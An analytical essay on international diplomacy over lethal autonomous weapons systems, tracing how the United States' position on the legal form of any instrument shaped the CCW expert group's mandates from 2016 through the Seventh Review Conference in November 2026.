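In September 2020 the American delegation argued that "form must follow function", meaning that states should decide what they wanted rules on LAWS to do before choosing between a treaty, a political declaration and something looser. Wood was still the US disarmament ambassador in Geneva, but there is no good evidence that he made the argument himself or spoke publicly about LAWS at any other session after 2016.

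This is a sensible rule for drafting, because whether a commitment should be binding depends partly on what it contains. A state may happily promise to share good practice but hesitate to accept a legal duty to do so. The argument is also more demanding than the 2016 condition, since it implies that once states have agreed on the function, they owe each other a serious discussion of the form.

At the group's session in December 2021, before the group had agreed on what a code of conduct would say, US State Department lawyer Josh Dorosin rejected a legally binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group spent its three sessions of 2021 exploring "possible recommendations on options", the task that states had written for it in April 2016. In the next round, delegations were still discussing proposals ranging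 from a binding instrument to no further legal measures.

By the standard of September 2020, Dorosin had chosen the form first, though the Americans could fairly reply that a code of conduct, like Meier's weapons-review document, would not rule out a later protocol.

In 2023 the United States joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in submitting draft articles on what existing humanitarian law already prohibits and requires for autonomous weapons. At a conference in The Hague, it also launched a non-binding declaration on military uses of AI, based on Pentagon policy. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument", partly because states in the GGE continued to have basic disagreements.

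### What the 2023 mandate kept and changed

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new task. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) shows that the parties treated this as the same group that Decision 1 had established, still "adhering to the agreed recommendations" of 2016.

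This clearly resembles the American condition. In diplomatic usage, an "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so a government could work on the elements without conceding that they would become law.

The 2023 mandate left much less open than the 2016 one, which had allowed the group to finish without making recommendations. The group was now asked to produce something that looked like part of an agreement, with only the legal nature of that agreement left undecided.

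Unlike the 2016 condition, which expressed only the US government's understanding of its own consent, the 2023 wording applied to everyone. It therefore hindered a state that wanted to fix the instrument as non-binding as much as one that wanted to fix it as a treaty. It is unclear who proposed the wording.

### The draft text and the votes in New York

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of comments. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, repeats the wording about not prejudging the nature of the instrument. It also states that no part of the text has consensus until the whole text does.

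Many governments thought this draft was ready to negotiate from. Brazil said so for 42 countries in September 2025, and by November Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) had submitted a paper saying the same on behalf of 44, themselves included. The 44 included France, which had rejected treaty negotiations alongside the United States in 2018, and Germany. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) put the count at 76 states, 70 of them among the 128 parties the CCW had by then.

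The United States moved from support to opposition in UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it was among 166 states that voted for a resolution on the subject, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In November 2025 it joined those three and Israel in voting against the next one in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. The obvious explanation is that a new administration had taken office in between. The text may also have contributed, since the 2025 draft published by the United Nations noted the Secretary-General's calls to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument.

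On 29 October 2026, the First Committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to ask CCW states to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the same five opponents as the year before. The passage he quotes does not require the instrument to be binding. If the United States had only wanted to keep the legal form open, it could have accepted that request. Other paragraphs of the resolution might have given it reasons to object, but the vote suggests that American diplomats had come to oppose negotiation itself, whatever legal form the result took.

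### September 2026: the agreed elements

The group finished its work on 4 September 2026. That morning, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that three diplomats thought American and Russian opposition might prevent agreement. The group adopted a report by consensus, but IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post account in which the two countries forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected.

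Other delegations described the cuts at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript on the UN's site titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the draft had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had included, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker. Neither country named the delegations responsible.

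The provisions that survived still went further than anything the group had agreed before. The group now had an agreed description of LAWS as weapons integrated with other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that, under the other provisions, states should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, without agreeing on specific prohibitions.

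The American delegate at the preparatory meeting was pleased with the result, especially the description of LAWS, which the delegate said had long eluded the group. The delegate then asked for more time, saying that states still needed to work out in more detail how existing law applied to these weapons and when a modified system should go through a new review. In the delegate's view, that would almost certainly take a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and perhaps subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. Ten years earlier, almost to the week, American delegates had told another preparatory meeting that the subject needed more discussion before a formal group took it up.

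### November 2026: "negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

On 4 November the United States dropped its language about leaving the outcome open. According to 日本時事新聞, it argued in a working paper for the Seventh Review Conference that a non-binding text would be best, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said in the paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions on LAWS. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a report to the Eighth Review Conference in 2031.

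Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a protocol within a year, while Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, suggested two years. The table follows the comparison that 日本時事新聞 drew from the conference documents.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
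| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda that day, and the parties never adopted it or their rules of procedure. The fullest account of the bargaining over LAWS is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which usually means that states disagree about the wording. On Friday night an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" replaced the "protocol". At about two on Saturday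 morning the text on the screen still used the word "negotiate". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced it, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but his account of the last hours is mostly about Russia. He reports that the Russian delegation objected to the word "negotiate" and said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. He is less specific about the American role. He says both countries gradually weakened the text during the week, and the majority made concessions to win them over. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told AFP that "some countries" had objected to "negotiate" but did not name them (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

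The final mandate resembles the 2023 one and also leaves the nature of the instrument open, but the group must now write the instrument rather than just its elements. It must also recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The United States got its ten days a year and no commitment to a treaty, but not the five years it had asked for or a decision that the text would be non-binding. The formula it had favoured in 2016 had in effect become the compromise between its new position and that of the treaty's supporters.

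### Did the condition keep the major powers in, or let them stall?

Defenders of the open-ended approach can point to the CCW's membership. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, stresses that the CCW's members include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. A protocol that the United States, Russia, China and India declined to join would not restrict the weapons that matter most. Singapore made this argument in September 2026, when it called a binding instrument the gold standard but said that a premature one, without the states that develop LAWS, would hardly be effective. Japan and South Korea also wanted the major states to remain involved, and India asked for enough time to continue deliberating.

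The group has also slowly built up areas of agreement. India described the 2026 elements as building on the eleven guiding principles and making them more concrete. The United States and Russia accepted an agreed description of LAWS. Russia had cited the lack of one in 2016 when it resisted creating the group. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement", while acknowledging that others might see the glass as half empty.

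This case shows that the powers stayed, but it is weaker evidence of why they did. The veto gave the United States good reason to stay whether or not it had stated a condition. An open mandate probably helped to keep Russia, which in 2016 had not ruled out leaving, but Russia would have insisted on that mandate anyway.

Critics point to how long the process has taken. The experts who prepared Protocol V went from their first mandate to an adopted text in under two years. The GGE on LAWS has existed for ten years and held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 alone, without a mandate to negotiate. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that the latest decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". In den Bosch had told Reuters (2026) in March that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments".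 Panama was so doubtful about further discussion that it proposed limiting the group to at most five days of meetings a year unless the parties let the group negotiate.

The American record supports much of this complaint. In 2014 US officials called it premature to consider where the talks might lead. They called a formal group premature in 2016, said in 2023 that it was not the right time for treaty negotiations, and asked for several more years in 2026. Each request was defensible on its own. In 2016, for example, states did not agree on what LAWS were. But by September 2026 they had an agreed description, which the American delegate praised, and the reasons for delay concerned other subjects. The November working paper then said that no need for new restrictions had been shown. A government that holds that view may want more discussion for other purposes, but it does not need the discussion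 to decide whether to have a treaty.

Blaming the condition for the lost decade would still go too far. Even without it, the United States or Russia could have vetoed negotiations in any year. Supporters of a treaty could also have started talks outside the CCW, as states had done on cluster munitions. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaigners' count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, which is more than enough to do so. Most of them preferred to keep trying in the CCW. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the subject out of the convention would leave the talks more divided.

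The critics therefore describe American conduct since about 2021 better, although the condition served mainly as a respectable way to explain a refusal that the veto already allowed. The next group meets on 1 March 2027. Its recommendation on whether the instrument should be binding is due in 2028 and will also need consensus.
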